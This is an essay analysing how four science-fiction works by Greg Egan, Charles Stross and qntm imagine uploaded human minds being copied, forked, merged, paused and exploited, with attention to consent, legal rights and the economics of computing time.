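# How science fiction has imagined digital minds copying themselves, from Greg Egan to qntm's "Lena"

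## What copying a mind means, and the four works that explore it

Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind as a computer program. Science fiction writers have explored the idea for decades, and some have focused on the fact that anyone who holds such a program can copy it. Four works have done much to shape how people picture this: Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) and *Diaspora* (1997), Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), and "Lena" (2021), a short story by the British programmer and writer Sam Hughes, who publishes as qntm. Writers on artificial intelligence and the long-term future have since drawn on these works when arguing about whether digital minds should be free to copy themselves.

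From here on, "upload" means a mind run as software after a brain has been scanned, and "original" means the person, biological or digital, who was copied. The four works use different words for an upload (a Copy, a citizen, a ghost, an image), but the differences in their rules for copying matter more.

Nobody has made a human upload. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to a chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Fictional uploads are meant to be emulations,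 which scientists are far from being able to make. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but no method yet records every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

In November 2026 Stanford University announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model that its scientists hope to train on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Even if the model works, it would probably count as a simulation, because it relies on functional MRI, which cannot resolve single neurons.

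### Why software can do what a brain cannot

A brain stores its memories in tissue, and mapping every connection in that tissue destroys it. Technicians fix a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. A living brain runs at its own pace, and nobody can stop it for a month and restart it.

At any moment, a running program has a state, which is a very long list of numbers. For an upload, the list would include the strength of each connection and the activity of each neuron. The computer repeatedly applies a rule to the list to produce the next one. The things that happen to uploads in the four works follow from this. Copying the list to a second machine creates a second mind with the same memories. If the computer keeps the list but stops applying the rule, the mind is paused, whether for an hour or a century. Applying the rule more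 or fewer times per second makes the mind run faster or slower. Erasing every stored version of the list destroys the mind.

An instance is one running version of a stored mind, so a single file may have no instances, one, or a million. Subjective time is time as the running mind experiences it. At the start of *Permutation City*, a Copy runs seventeen times slower than a living brain, so his twenty-minute shower lasts five hours and forty minutes in the outside world. He takes it partly to waste his original's money on the calculations.

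The upload need not notice any of this, because nothing in the list changes during a pause. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions about the novel, Egan goes further and says that the order in which a computer works out a Copy's states should make no difference to what the Copy experiences. This is a much bolder claim, and a reader can accept the one about pauses without accepting it. Egan also concedes that, in practice, jumping a mind ten seconds ahead without computing the thousands of states in between would almost certainly be impossible. So pausing a mind takes almost no computing power, running it slowly takes little, and running it fast requires more hardware.

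The four works treat such a program as able to feel. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, a blog post about what realistic computer versions of people would be like, defends that view with a thought experiment in which every neuron in a person's head is replaced, one at a time, with an electronic part that sends exactly the same signals. The person's behaviour never changes. If their experience had been fading, they would have noticed and said so, which would be a change in behaviour. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a person who was losing experience would notice. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue can accept that the behaviour would be identical and still deny that the electronic version is conscious. The discussion below assumes that these programs can feel, because otherwise there is little in these stories to worry about.

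### A week in two lives

Tove Lindqvist, an invented example, is a sixty-year-old engineer who is dying. A clinic scans her brain, which destroys it, and starts the upload in a small virtual flat. She wakes remembering everything up to the anaesthetic. At this point there is one stored mind and one running instance of it.

Some months later, Tove has a bridge inspection report due in the same week that her sister Britt, who has not spoken to her in years, wants to talk. On Monday at nine Tove forks, meaning she starts a second running version of her mind, which has its own experiences from then on. The Tove who was already running will spend the week with Britt while the new one writes the report, running at four times normal speed. The following Monday they will merge, combining both forks' memories into one mind. Both remember making this plan and think it sensible.

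Their interests diverge before their memories do. At one second past nine the two are almost identical, but one is about to see her sister, Britt, and the other is about to sit down with load tables. Both had been looking forward to seeing Britt, and only one of them will. They also have only one bank account between them.

The memories take a little longer to diverge. Cold Takes makes the same point about digital people in general, that each begins by thinking just like the person it came from and gradually diverges as it lives its own life. By the second Monday the first Tove has lived seven days and the second twenty-eight, nearly all of them alone. The report writer has found an error in a bridge that Tove designed at thirty-five and wants to tell the authorities, whatever it costs in damages. The other has made peace with Britt and promised her the savings. Each has acted as Tove would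 have after the same experiences.

Merging is therefore no longer a formality. A merged Tove could perhaps remember both weeks, much as people remember two holidays, but she could not give the savings to Britt and also keep them for the damages. One decision has to be dropped, and each fork has a reason to want it to be the other's. Merging is also technically harder than forking. A machine can copy a list of numbers without using their meaning, but to merge two lists it would need a way to tell which numbers carry which memory. Learning changes connections in many places, so the two Toves now hold different numbers in the same spots. Programmers, who gave us the words "fork" and "merge", face a small version of this problem when two people edit the same line of a file.

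If merging means that the report writer's memories go into the other Tove and her own instance stops, she may see that as coming home or as dying. They agreed on the plan without settling which it would be.

### Five powers inside one freedom

People who speak of a "freedom to copy" tend to run together five powers, and Tove's week pulls them apart.

Tove copied herself, which took access to her own file and a machine to run the copy on. Being able to do that doesn't mean she can refuse to be copied. The clinic may still have last year's scan, and if an employee runs it, there is a third Tove whom the other two may never hear about. A law against this would help only if someone could detect the breach. In this report, "copying right" means the power, legal or practical, to decide whether a mind is copied. The mind itself, its original, an owner or a government may hold that power.

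Somebody then decides how fast a copy runs, what surroundings it has, what work it does, and whether it learns what it is. Tove chose fourfold speed and solitude for the report writer while she still half expected to be the one who saw Britt. Somebody also decides when a copy ends. That could be the copy or someone else, and they may disagree about whether it should go on. Cold Takes describes an optimistic scenario in which the law requires a server's owner to stop running any digital person who asks to stop, and bars the owner from changing a person's surroundings without consent.

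The fifth and last power concerns resources. An upload can't run without processor time, so the right to exist is worth little without some claim on a computer. In Cold Takes, digital people start life with a prepaid server contract that lasts until at least a hundred years after the biological person's birth. For Tove, that would mean forty years. Anyone who wants to copy themselves must first secure a similarly long guarantee for the copy, so the fifth power limits the first.

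A society could grant some of these powers and withhold the rest, with very different results. Someone who can copy themselves and fully control how the copies run gains power over somebody else. If every new copy instead gets an automatic claim on shared hardware, whoever copies most gets the largest share.

The first power raises a problem of consent. The report writer remembers wanting to press the button, and remembers her hand moving, but she began to run only afterwards. The instance that pressed it is the one now talking to Britt. Tove agreed on Monday morning that someone would get the load tables, but the one who got them had no chance to say no once she knew that she was the one. Egan opens *Permutation City* with this problem, when a man wakes as a Copy, remembers choosing the scan freely, and wants out. A philosopher may object that both forks continue the person who chose, and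 so both inherit the choice. Cold Takes, asked whether a digital copy of a person would be that person, answers "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much". That may be right for forecasting how such a technology would change the world, but it does matter for consent.

### The four works

The idea of uploading a mind is older than the four works discussed here. The examples in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Upload* entry go back to a 1943 story in which a suicidal man's despair imprints itself on a supercomputer, and by the later 1980s the idea was close to a cliché. Stories often treated uploading as a move, in which one mind leaves a body and arrives in a machine. These four works give much more attention to what happens when the uploaded mind is a file, which can be copied.

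Orion/Millennium published Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* in London in 1994, and it won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Egan, Greg* entry. It opens in 2045, when people who can afford a scan can live on as Copies, which run slowly and are vulnerable to changes in the price of computing. One man makes Copies of himself to use as subjects in his own experiments.

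The 1997 novel *Diaspora* begins almost a thousand years later, when many of humanity's descendants live as software citizens in communities called polises. Its opening chapter, *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), which the magazine *Interzone* also printed separately, describes a citizen who grows from a "mind seed", a string of code something like a genome. The citizen is not strictly an upload, since nobody scanned a brain to make it, but it is software, so the same questions about copying apply.

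*Accelerando* is a fix-up, a novel assembled from previously published stories. Stross published the nine stories in *Asimov's* between June 2001 and December 2004, and Ace Books published the novel in July 2005. The book follows one family through a century in which computing power grows explosively, and people, companies and stranger things run as software on more and more of the matter in the solar system.

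"Lena" is by far the shortest of the four works. qntm put it online in 2021 and later included it in the collection *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories*. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article, with no scenes or dialogue, written some decades from now about the first brain scan that anyone could run.

### Four questions to put to each

The works differ so much in length, tone and period that it is more useful to compare their rules for copying than their plots. Four questions make that comparison possible.

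The mind itself, its original, an employer, a court or a stranger with the file may start a copy. Whoever does so holds the copying right in practice, even if the law of the imagined world gives it to someone else.

A running copy may or may not be allowed to own property, refuse work, change its own speed, move to another computer or copy itself. Even if people freely choose to be copied, their copies can still be servants.

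The third question is what limits the number of copies. If every instance of one mind forks once a week, there are 1,024 of them after ten weeks and more than a million after twenty. The copy population is the total number of running instances, whether they descend from one mind or from copying in general. Something has to limit it, whether a shortage of hardware, a law, a custom, or the fact that few minds want to fork. A fixed stock of machines limits total subjective time, but it can run a thousand instances instead of one if each runs at a thousandth of the speed, so somebody still has to decide how to divide that time.

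The most obvious way for a copy to end is deletion. A copy may also end in a merge, if its own instance stops after its memories are transferred elsewhere. Or someone may pause it and never restart it, because the money ran out or nobody remembered. Since a copy feels nothing during a pause, it would not know that it had ended.

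## Copying by choice in Greg Egan's Permutation City and Diaspora

People in *Permutation City* can become Copies without dying, because by 2020 scanners can map the neurons of a living brain from outside the skull. John Vines, a Boston neurosurgeon, runs the first conscious Copy in 2024, from a scan of himself. The Copy's first words are "This is like being buried alive", and he asks to get out. Vines shuts him down, then repeats the demonstration several times. Vines reasons that an exact rerun can't cause any distress that the first run didn't.

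In Egan's prologue, people in 2045 mostly use the technology as a last resort. The very old and the terminally ill account for ninety-eight per cent of Copies, and fifteen per cent of these still decide, usually within hours of waking, that they can't live this way. Some young and healthy people have tried it out of curiosity, and all of their Copies have chosen to stop.

In *Permutation City*, a Copy wakes with a simulated body in a simulated room. Separate programs imitate organs such as the liver and thyroid gland, without modeling their atoms. The software simulates the neurons in the most detail and draws the room sharply only where the Copy is looking. Relatives who want to visit even a rich Copy have to slow their own minds seventeenfold, so an afternoon's visit takes half a week.

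### Durham's missing exit

In *Permutation City*, Paul Durham wakes in a sunlit bedroom in Sydney in June 2045 with a vague sense that he has done something foolish, then remembers the scan. He is the fifth Copy that Durham has made of himself. He remembers watching from outside as the other four ranted, complained and ended their own runs within fifteen subjective minutes.

He decides to do the same. Deep in the menus he finds an icon of a cartoon figure under a parachute, since people call this "baling out". He confirms the request, and a red box containing a parachute appears. He straps it on and tells his original to stop wasting his life on a project he doesn't have the strength for. When he pulls the release lever, it comes off in his hand.

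The pack contains a letter signed Paul. In it, the original explains that he was ambivalent right up to the scan and couldn't afford to discard this Copy and pay for another, so he delayed waking the Copy and found someone to alter the software. He trusts that the Copy will accept the situation gracefully. When the Copy tries to phone Elizabeth, Durham's partner, he finds that the original has cut off the line too.

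The original's consent may not bind the Copy. Even if forks inherit every choice made before they split, the letter raises a problem of timing. Durham decided to remove the exit after the scan, so the Copy took no part in that decision and has no memory of it. The Copy did agree to the scan, and he admits that nobody forced or deceived him. But he is also sure that he would never have gone ahead without a way out, so the original removed a condition of his consent.

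Durham gives up nothing by doing this, because he stays outside with the flat, the money and Elizabeth. He could call it self-control, but a smoker who throws away his own cigarettes is the one who will want them tomorrow. The Copy sees the difference at once and is ashamed, because he recognises Durham's reasoning as his own.

Even if the lever had worked, the Copy's consent would have been weak. He realises that throughout his preparations he took comfort from the man who would remain flesh and blood, and so never really pictured waking up as the Copy. People also join armies without picturing battle, and most countries hold them to their enlistment, but recruits' service ends and they can complain to a court.

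The Copy's only bargaining power is that Durham needs a willing subject for his experiments. He demands to be an equal partner, and Durham agrees so readily that the Copy has second thoughts. Soon afterwards Durham runs a duplicate of him as an experimental control, deletes one of the two to save money, and asks what difference it makes which one, since they were identical. While the Copy sleeps, Durham switches off part of his simulated body, also to save money. Durham promises not to do this again only after the Copy threatens to stop cooperating.

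Durham treated the earlier Copies worse. He reran them hundreds of times, changing their surroundings to try to stop them wanting to leave. Vines's excuse doesn't apply here, because each change made the run a new experience, and each run ended with somebody new who wanted to get out.

### What the law protects

In 2045 a Copy is not legally human. Every Copy must have a working exit, but only because an international technical standard for software requires it. Durham admits in his letter that the tampering "wasn't strictly legal", but this is little help to the Copy, who can't telephone anyone.

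Five years later Copies still have no human rights, but rich ones can pay lawyers to protect them. Thomas Riemann, a Copy who keeps a virtual office in Frankfurt, runs on hardware owned by a foundation he set up before his death, so the laws that protect the foundation's property also keep him safe. The foundation pays its senior lawyers almost a million a year each and lobbies for better laws. A report he has received predicts that Copies will have full human rights by the early 2060s, at least in Europe.

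Durham, now a salesman, visits Riemann and argues that any such rights won't last. He expects the number of rich Copies to grow until the majority, who can't afford to join them, turn on them. He thinks governments will then confiscate the trusts and destroy the scan files. Riemann answers that scanning will one day cost no more than a vaccine once did, and that everyone who wants to will become a Copy. Both think the present arrangement is unstable, but they disagree about whether cheap computing or the backlash will come first.

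Francesca Deluca, who has no money, has the most secure right in *Permutation City* to decide whether she is copied. She is dying of liver cancer, and her daughter Maria, a programmer, is desperate to pay for a scan. Francesca thinks Copies are intelligent, but she wouldn't see a Copy of her running at some later date as herself, so a scan wouldn't make her feel any better about dying. Maria replies that a twenty-year-old can't picture herself at fifty either, and that this is no reason to dismiss the older woman. That's a good reply, but it doesn't settle who gets to decide. Francesca's refusal is secure only while no file of her exists, because after that it depends on whoever keeps the file.

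### Computing time

Copies without their own hardware buy processor time on a world market. In November 2050, a group of south-east Asian governments testing a plan to steer typhoons away from cities outbids every other customer for all the computing power available. A few thousand Copies depend on that market. One of them, Peer, learns from his lover Kate that he had stopped running for more than ten hours without noticing.

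Peer and Kate normally run sixty-seven times slower than a living brain, so they experience five or six days in a calendar year, while Riemann experiences about three weeks. In *Attempting Immortality*, the literary scholar Farnell (2000) describes this with Egan's phrase "economics of ontology", meaning that a Copy's existence depends on financial transactions. Waiting for cheaper computers hasn't helped, because the price of computing in the novel has been rising for fifteen years.

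The same prices limit the number of Copies. Durham can't afford to keep two of himself running while they sit idle. His Copy also begins to doubt the trust fund meant to support him afterwards, since Durham might prefer to save for his own deathbed scan. Reluctance also limits the number. When Durham offers Riemann a second version of himself as insurance, Riemann says he has no wish to run one, though he could easily pay. The subject is close to taboo among Copies.

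Other rich Copies feel differently, and Kate has heard that at least two have already paid Durham for a second version. She can't afford his price, but she has found a programmer who will hide her and Peer as stowaways in a virtual city that Durham has commissioned. She plans to fork and leave one version of herself where she is, because she and Peer don't want to lose each other. Peer is frightened. He has changed his body, moods and memories many times, but one person has always been left to take responsibility. He selects "clarity" from a menu of mental states, then agrees. Peer chose the change himself, but it is still hard to know how much his consent means, because someone who can edit his mood before deciding can agree to almost anything.

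### If every mind exists anyway

Durham's experiments on his Copy lead to the dust theory. The Copy counts to ten while the computer works out his mental states at longer and longer intervals, and later in scrambled order, but he feels nothing odd. He reasons that if the order of the states makes no difference, perhaps nothing about the machinery does, and only the pattern matters. In that case, events scattered at random through space and time could make up a mind if they contained the right pattern. With enough of this "dust", every possible mind would already exist and be having its experiences.

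For anyone who believes this, the number of copies doesn't matter, because running a Copy doesn't create a mind and deleting one doesn't remove it. Peer partly lives by this idea, and says one computation a year would suit him just as well. Kate, who belongs to the same movement of Copies, worries that the less the outside world needs to think about them, the more danger they are in. Durham acts on the idea by selling rich Copies places, at two million ecus each, in a universe that a computer only has to start. After that, the universe will assemble itself from the dust without hardware.

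The dust theory is suspiciously convenient for whoever controls the Copies' files. If every mind exists whether or not anyone runs it, Durham's hundreds of reruns harmed nobody, and a million more wouldn't either. That conclusion needs strong support, and Egan doesn't think it has any. In his answers to readers, he concedes that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state fixes the outcome however the computer calculates it. He takes the theory "not very seriously", though he knows of no convincing refutation by logic alone. Some readers object that a mind's states must cause one another, but they assume what they need to show, because the theory treats causation as only a correlation between states.

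Egan himself objects that if every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, the arrangements in which chaos surrounds those observers would outnumber the orderly ones by billions to one. We should then expect to see chaos, but we observe uniform physical laws. This counts heavily against the idea that every possible mind exists, but it doesn't settle Vines's question of whether two identical runs are worse than one.

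The theory also casts doubt on the prologue. Riemann's staff find that Durham was in a psychiatric ward from 2035 until late 2045, including the month when his Copy supposedly woke. Egan writes that Durham "seemed to be a Copy" in these experiments, and after each shutdown woke to find some other explanation. The argument about the exit is the same whether or not the Copy ever ran on a machine.

Durham's universe does start, and while it lasts the Copies in it can live for as long as they like. Farnell discusses a much later Durham, who has had enough after about twenty-five lives. Durham rebuilds himself instead of deleting himself, and the change is so thorough that the result is, in the novel's words, a "software child" who has merely inherited his memories. Farnell calls that a death. By the same test, Peer may have died several times.

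### Minds that nobody asked

Durham also hires Maria to work on her hobby, the Autoverse, a simulated world with its own simplified chemistry. He asks her to design a planet there and a single organism that could evolve into a whole biosphere. He tells her it is only a thought experiment, because no computer on Earth could run it, but he then runs it in his new universe. The organism's descendants evolve into the Lambertians, intelligent, insect-like creatures that think in swarms. When the Copies claim to have created them, the Lambertians reject the idea. Their own explanation of their world overrides the rules of Durham's universe, which collapses.

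Egan's greatest regret about *Permutation City* is that he treated the evolution of intelligent life in a simulation as an ordinary science-fiction idea. Some years later he realised that anyone who really did it would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because getting from microbes to minds that way means billions of sentient creatures struggling and dying. Our own ancestors went through it, but he doesn't think that gives us the right to put anyone else through it. He applies the same argument to artificial intelligence. He accepts using evolution to improve simple programs, but says that breeding, testing and killing millions of sentient ones would be "an abomination", and that an AI created this way could justly despise its makers.

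Egan objects to how much suffering the method requires, so it is no defense of Durham to say that parents don't ask their children's permission either. The objection also applies to copying, because Durham's reruns used a similar method. He varied the conditions, discarded every Copy who wanted to leave, and tried again.

### How Diaspora makes a citizen

*Diaspora* describes a society designed with some of these worries in mind. Its software citizens live in polises, each running on its own computer. One polis, Konishi, is two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra, with backups all over the solar system. Most citizens have between one and twenty parents, but about once every thirty years the conceptory, the software that creates new citizens, makes an orphan.

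The conceptory begins with a mind seed, which has a billion short fields, each holding one of sixty-four possible instructions. In some fields, only one instruction produces a working mind. In others, several do, and their effects are known. The rest are unexplored. For an orphan, the conceptory chooses at random among the instructions known to work, then picks a thousand unexplored fields and tries a new instruction in each. It usually can't calculate the result in advance, because doing so would amount to growing the mind.

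In Diaspora, the software that creates new citizens grows an orphan's mind and checks it after every round, ready to stop at the first sign of damage. At check number 5,023 the orphan, Yatima, meets the polis's definition of self-awareness and becomes a citizen. From then on nobody can alter Yatima's mind without consent. This rule is part of the operating system, so there is no separate mechanism that anyone could sabotage. The citizens accept the risk that one of them who goes mad may suffer for centuries, too damaged to authorise help or to choose to die.

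Until check 5,023, the conceptory may end Yatima's life if it finds a fault. Konishi's citizens chose this precaution to spare a damaged mind from endless pain, and it is far gentler than evolving minds in the Autoverse. But well before that check, Yatima has acquired a name, made friends, and protested when one of them wanted to watch an asteroid instead of playing. A reader may still wonder whether the cutoff comes too late, and whether an orphan who can say "Play with me!" already has some claim to life.

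### A thousand launches

In *Diaspora*, people in the Solar System learn in 2996 that two neutron stars are about to collide, and radiation from the collision ravages the Earth. According to Egan's synopsis, the survivors launch a thousand polises into interstellar space to find out why it happened. The polises are all clones of one polis, Carter-Zimmerman, so each citizen who joins in full forks a thousand times.

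In Egan's *Wang's Carpets*, a story that became part of *Diaspora*, Paolo Venetti, a digital citizen of a polis, waits in a marble bath to be cloned. Each Paolo learns which one he is by counting a bell's chimes. One means he is still on Earth, two mean he has reached a star with no life around it, and three mean there is life. Each citizen has decided beforehand which of these outcomes to wake for. More than half don't want to wake at a lifeless star, so the polis runs there with less than half its population.

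Cloning a thousand times therefore doesn't produce a thousand running minds. A clone that never wakes is a file with no experience to lose, so the citizens settle most questions about ending a clone by deciding whether to start it. Distance makes merging difficult, and in practice the clones separate for good. The Paolo who hears three chimes is at Vega, about twenty-seven light-years away, and any memories he sent home would reach an Earth Paolo who had lived through all those years of travel himself.

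Unlike Durham, Paolo has thought through each possible waking as something that will happen to him, and he is content with every one, so his consent covers his clones much better than Durham's did. It is also easier to give, because none of his possible futures is a locked flat in Sydney. The simulated lizards around the bath are an exception, since they are going too and nobody asked them.

### One polis that keeps copying

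The citizens of *Diaspora* send out a thousand copies of their society but don't keep multiplying, although they could send a million and each of those could build more. They have little reason to. They don't age, so they needn't replace the dead, and a whole polis fits in a machine under the tundra. They launched the copies to get an answer, and one polis per star is enough for that. In one contemptuous line, the novel describes conquering the galaxy as what bacteria would do if they had spaceships, since they know no better and have no choice. Citizens can rewrite their own desires, so they can drop any urge to multiply.

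That explains why most of them hold back, but not why all of them would. Suppose 999 of the polises stay as they are and one doubles its numbers every thousand years. After ten thousand years it would be 1,024 polises, more than all the rest combined. After thirty-eight thousand it would need more than 270 billion stars, roughly as many as the Milky Way has. Distance would slow it down, since a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes about a million years to cross the galaxy, but the galaxy is more than ten thousand times older than that.

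The expanding polises could fill the galaxy even if nine branches in ten lost interest in expanding. Forks diverge, and after a few thousand years many branches would probably find something better to do. Those branches would stop multiplying, so the next generation would come from the ones that still wanted to expand. Stross starts from rivals like these in *Accelerando*.

Egan's thousand polises set out as copies of one community, with the same people and the same tastes, so a rebel is less likely among them than among a thousand groups of strangers. If one polis did become expansionist, the others could stop it only by force or by getting to the stars first. Konishi can guarantee consent because its citizens live inside the machine that enforces it, but a polis in deep space can build a new machine with different rules.

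## Copying under debt, competition and ownership in Accelerando and Lena

In *Diaspora*, the operating system protects every citizen from tampering, but in *Accelerando* only the law could protect uploads. When the novel begins, nobody has written any law for them, and the first uploads to need one are lobsters.

### A contract for lobsters

In the first chapter of Stross's novel, researchers in San Diego are uploading spiny lobsters one neuron at a time. The uploads absorb an expert system, break into the website of the Moscow Windows NT User Group and telephone Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away. They want to get away from human beings. Manfred takes them for a Russian spy program that fears deletion, and suggests they post themselves on a file-sharing network, where nobody could erase every copy. The idea horrifies them ("Am not open source!"), because anyone who downloaded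 a copy could do what they liked with it.

Manfred finds the lobsters a job instead. Bob Franklin, an investor, wants to build a self-replicating factory on a comet, too far away for anyone on Earth to steer. Franklin is willing to use the lobsters as crew, and assumes he will buy the rights to them from Jim Bezier, whose laboratory made them. Manfred won't allow this, and tells Franklin to give the lobsters an employment contract or forget the deal.

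Franklin protests that the uploaded lobsters are only software, about ten million neurons attached to a syntax engine, and may not be sentient. Manfred replies that people will say the same about Franklin once he is an upload. He argues that six other companies are working on uploading, that none of them has thought about the legal status of the results, and that whatever Franklin does now will set the pattern. He doesn't insist that a lobster is worth as much as a human.

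This is urgent because Bezier hopes to settle a tax bill by giving the Pentagon uploaded cats to guide its bombs. Pamela, Manfred's fiancée, works for the tax authorities and doesn't think this would kill the cats, since anyone can restart their files. Manfred asks how she would like to wake up inside a bomb a thousand times and die each time.

Manfred's argument works on Franklin because Franklin expects to need the same protection. It would be less persuasive to someone who never intends to upload. A court could also decide that human uploads have rights and crustaceans don't, which would make the precedent of little use. The lobsters still benefit, and by the end of the book they have built starships.

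### Ghosts and what they owe

Sixty-odd years later, people in the novel fork casually. Manfred's grandson, Sirhan, lives in a city floating in Saturn's atmosphere. During an awkward dinner with his grandmother Pamela, now elderly, he forks temporary ghosts to search old etiquette manuals while he eats. Four more ghosts plan a banquet. These forks have little time to diverge, so they have less to quarrel about than the two Toves had after their week.

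Sirhan's childhood makes the idea harder to accept. His mother, Amber, kept resetting him in the hope that he would turn out better, so he lived from age two to seventeen several hundred times before his eighteenth birthday. In some parallel lives, which he later merged, he was a goatherd in ancient Egypt and a boy in 1950s Iowa. He remembers it all because he kept a record, which he thinks his mother never noticed. Sirhan maintains that the more people you are, the better you know who you are, but Pamela calls the whole business monstrous.

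In *Accelerando*, Sirhan sues an uploaded copy of his mother, Amber, for child support. The copy left for another star before he was born, in a ship the size of a drinks can. The original Amber stayed behind, married, had Sirhan, went bankrupt and died. When the copy returns after twenty-eight years, Sirhan, whom she has never met, claims nearly two decades of maintenance from her.

The law behind the claim makes the "undead" jointly and severally liable for their other incarnations' debts, so a creditor can demand the whole sum from any one of them. Without such a law, people could borrow money, die, and have a stored copy start again free of the debt. Interest is calculated on the time that passes back home, because a traveller moving close to the speed of light ages more slowly and could otherwise escape a debt by travelling. Stross doesn't give the interest rate, but at ten per cent a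 year a debt grows more than fourteenfold in twenty-eight years. Amber owes Sirhan several times the value of her ship, and he looks forward to bailiffs repossessing her mind.

The upload didn't agree to these debts or spend any of the money, and from light-years away she couldn't have stopped the woman who did. Durham's Copy was in a similar position when the lever came off in his hand. Both were bound by a decision that someone with the same past made after they had split. A fairer rule might make both forks responsible for debts from before the split, and make later debts the responsibility of whoever ran them up, unless the two had planned it together. But a court would then have to work out what two nearly identical people had intended, when one of them might be dead. The novel's rule is at least easy to enforce. It also makes every fork liable for the other's debts, which ought to make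 people more careful about forking than Sirhan is when he does it at dinner.

A trust fund, probably her father's work, rescues Amber by paying for new bodies for her and her crew.

### Outbid by faster minds

Amber has already learned on the voyage what it is like to be somebody's asset. In Stross's chapter "Nightfall", she wakes in a stone bedroom, where a voice tells her she has been dead for a third of a million years. Her captors have restarted her many times, and each of those instances died alone. They stored her as an investment in "human species futures", and now they want her to deal with an intruder. Amber asks whether they have done business with her before and, if so, why they woke a version that can't remember it. They avoid the question, and it suits them to bargain with someone who doesn't remember how the last deal went.

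After she escapes, Amber wonders what became of the people who built the place. She guesses that their companies got steadily better at moving scarce resources around, until they treated the builders as resources too. Her lover Pierre imagines a newly connected civilisation selling everything it owns to buy luxuries, until only the companies are left, "looking for someone to own". Both admit this is speculation, but something like it is happening back home. Automated systems known as Economics 2.0 have made capitalism obsolete, and machines are dismantling Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon to build computers.

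In *Survivor*, the final chapter (Stross, 2005), people with biological bodies can no longer live in the solar system. They live in huge spinning cylinders around brown dwarfs, objects too small to shine like ordinary stars. The minds that took over the old system, which humans call the Vile Offspring, command far more matter and energy than all the human settlements together. Unlike Egan's citizens, who choose to limit their expansion, Stross's humans live modestly on what is left after others have expanded.

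Their life isn't miserable. Children hunt robot toys across a public square, and a machine in every room can rebuild an injured body within a minute. Many civilisations that turned their planets into computers have burned out, and the narrator remarks that there seem to be advantages to not being too intelligent. On a bleak reading, these people survive because nobody more powerful currently wants their dim stars. They know very little about their neighbours, so they can't tell how long they will be left alone.

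Sirhan keeps his grandfather, Manfred, on file there. About every four months he lights a stick of incense and wakes Manfred, who soon asks what year it is. Manfred never remembers the previous visit, so after ten visits Sirhan and his wife write a briefing to save time. The briefing is truthful, though Sirhan is too polite to mention that Manfred is obsolete. Manfred can ask for a body whenever he likes, but he usually learns how much he has missed, gets frustrated and returns to storage. One day he decides to live again.

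### The most copied man in the world

"Lena" turns much the same procedure into an industry. A stored man wakes with no memory of the last time and is given a prepared account of the present. He is Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate whom scientists at the University of New Mexico scan in August 2031. The resulting brain image, MMAcevedo, is the first to run on a computer without quickly crashing. Acevedo survives the scan and becomes briefly famous.

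For eighteen years Acevedo keeps some control. Research groups make more than eighty copies, each with his permission or that of an organisation he set up to manage the rights. In 2049 it emerges that people are sharing the file without permission. Acevedo goes to court, but American courts repeatedly rule that he has no right to control how others use his brain image. MMAcevedo then becomes the most widely copied brain image, partly because it is free.

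Compression makes such control harder to keep. The original file takes up about 974 pebibytes, which would fill a large data centre's disks. Programmers later compress it losslessly to 6.75 tebibytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Eighty copies of the original would be easy to trace, but anyone could keep a compressed copy at home.

qntm names the Lenna test image and Henrietta Lacks among the story's influences. Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken*, explains that Lenna was a 1972 *Playboy* photograph of the model Lena Forsén, which researchers used in thousands of papers on image processing until it fell out of favour in the 2010s. She had agreed to pose for a magazine, and engineers made her a standard for testing software. Lacks was a cancer patient in Baltimore. In 1951 doctors took cells from her tumour without asking her, and laboratories all over the world still grow their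 descendants.

The fictional rulings also resemble a real one. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California decided that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, did not own the cells that researchers had taken from his spleen and turned into a commercial cell line, though he could sue his doctor for not telling him. Unlike the cells, MMAcevedo can object to what happens to it, but the courts in qntm's account consider whether the original has a copying right, not what the upload wants.

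### What an instance is told

Most uploads in "Lena" panic as soon as they wake, because they know what people do with uploads. Acevedo was scanned before anyone knew, so every instance of him wakes up cheerful, curious about the date and keen to hear which experiment he is in. Operators can skip the "red-washing" and "blue-washing" that other uploads need, procedures qntm never explains, and his good mood is a large part of his commercial value.

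Operators keep the copy of Acevedo cooperative by lying to him about the date and about his original. Years of trial and error have shown that he cooperates best if he believes it is the second quarter of 2033. If they say 2031 or 2032, he grows suspicious because his virtual surroundings are too good. A date in the 2040s leads to long questions about politics and society, and one after 2100 leads to disbelief or alarm. When he asks to speak to his original, operators say that the other Acevedo is overworked because the research has been so successful. If a job requires them to give the real year, they say that the original, who died in 2073, is enjoying his retirement.

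qntm sets all this out as an encyclopedia would, in the tone of an article about a type of pump. The article's imaginary authors call Acevedo "he" when they describe him waking up, and "it" when they reach the advice on managing him. They never complain or gloat. The reader has to work out what lies behind each fact. To learn that dates after 2100 alarm him, somebody must have tried them on him. The article puts the onset of dementia at the age of fifty-nine, given ideal care, and he was about twenty-one when he was in the scanner. Somebody must have run an instance for nearly forty subjective years to find that out.

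The article in "Lena" covers millions of instances of Acevedo and gives readers no reason to favor any one of them. A conventional story would probably have followed a single instance until he discovered the truth, giving readers somebody to root for.

### Working out the numbers

MMAcevedo does well at first in menial jobs such as driving vehicles or operating warehouse robots. At a "work ratio" of 0.33, its work gets worse after 200 to 300 subjective hours, and it rebels within another hundred. If that ratio means an instance works a third of the time, an employer gets 66 to 99 hours of good work from each one.

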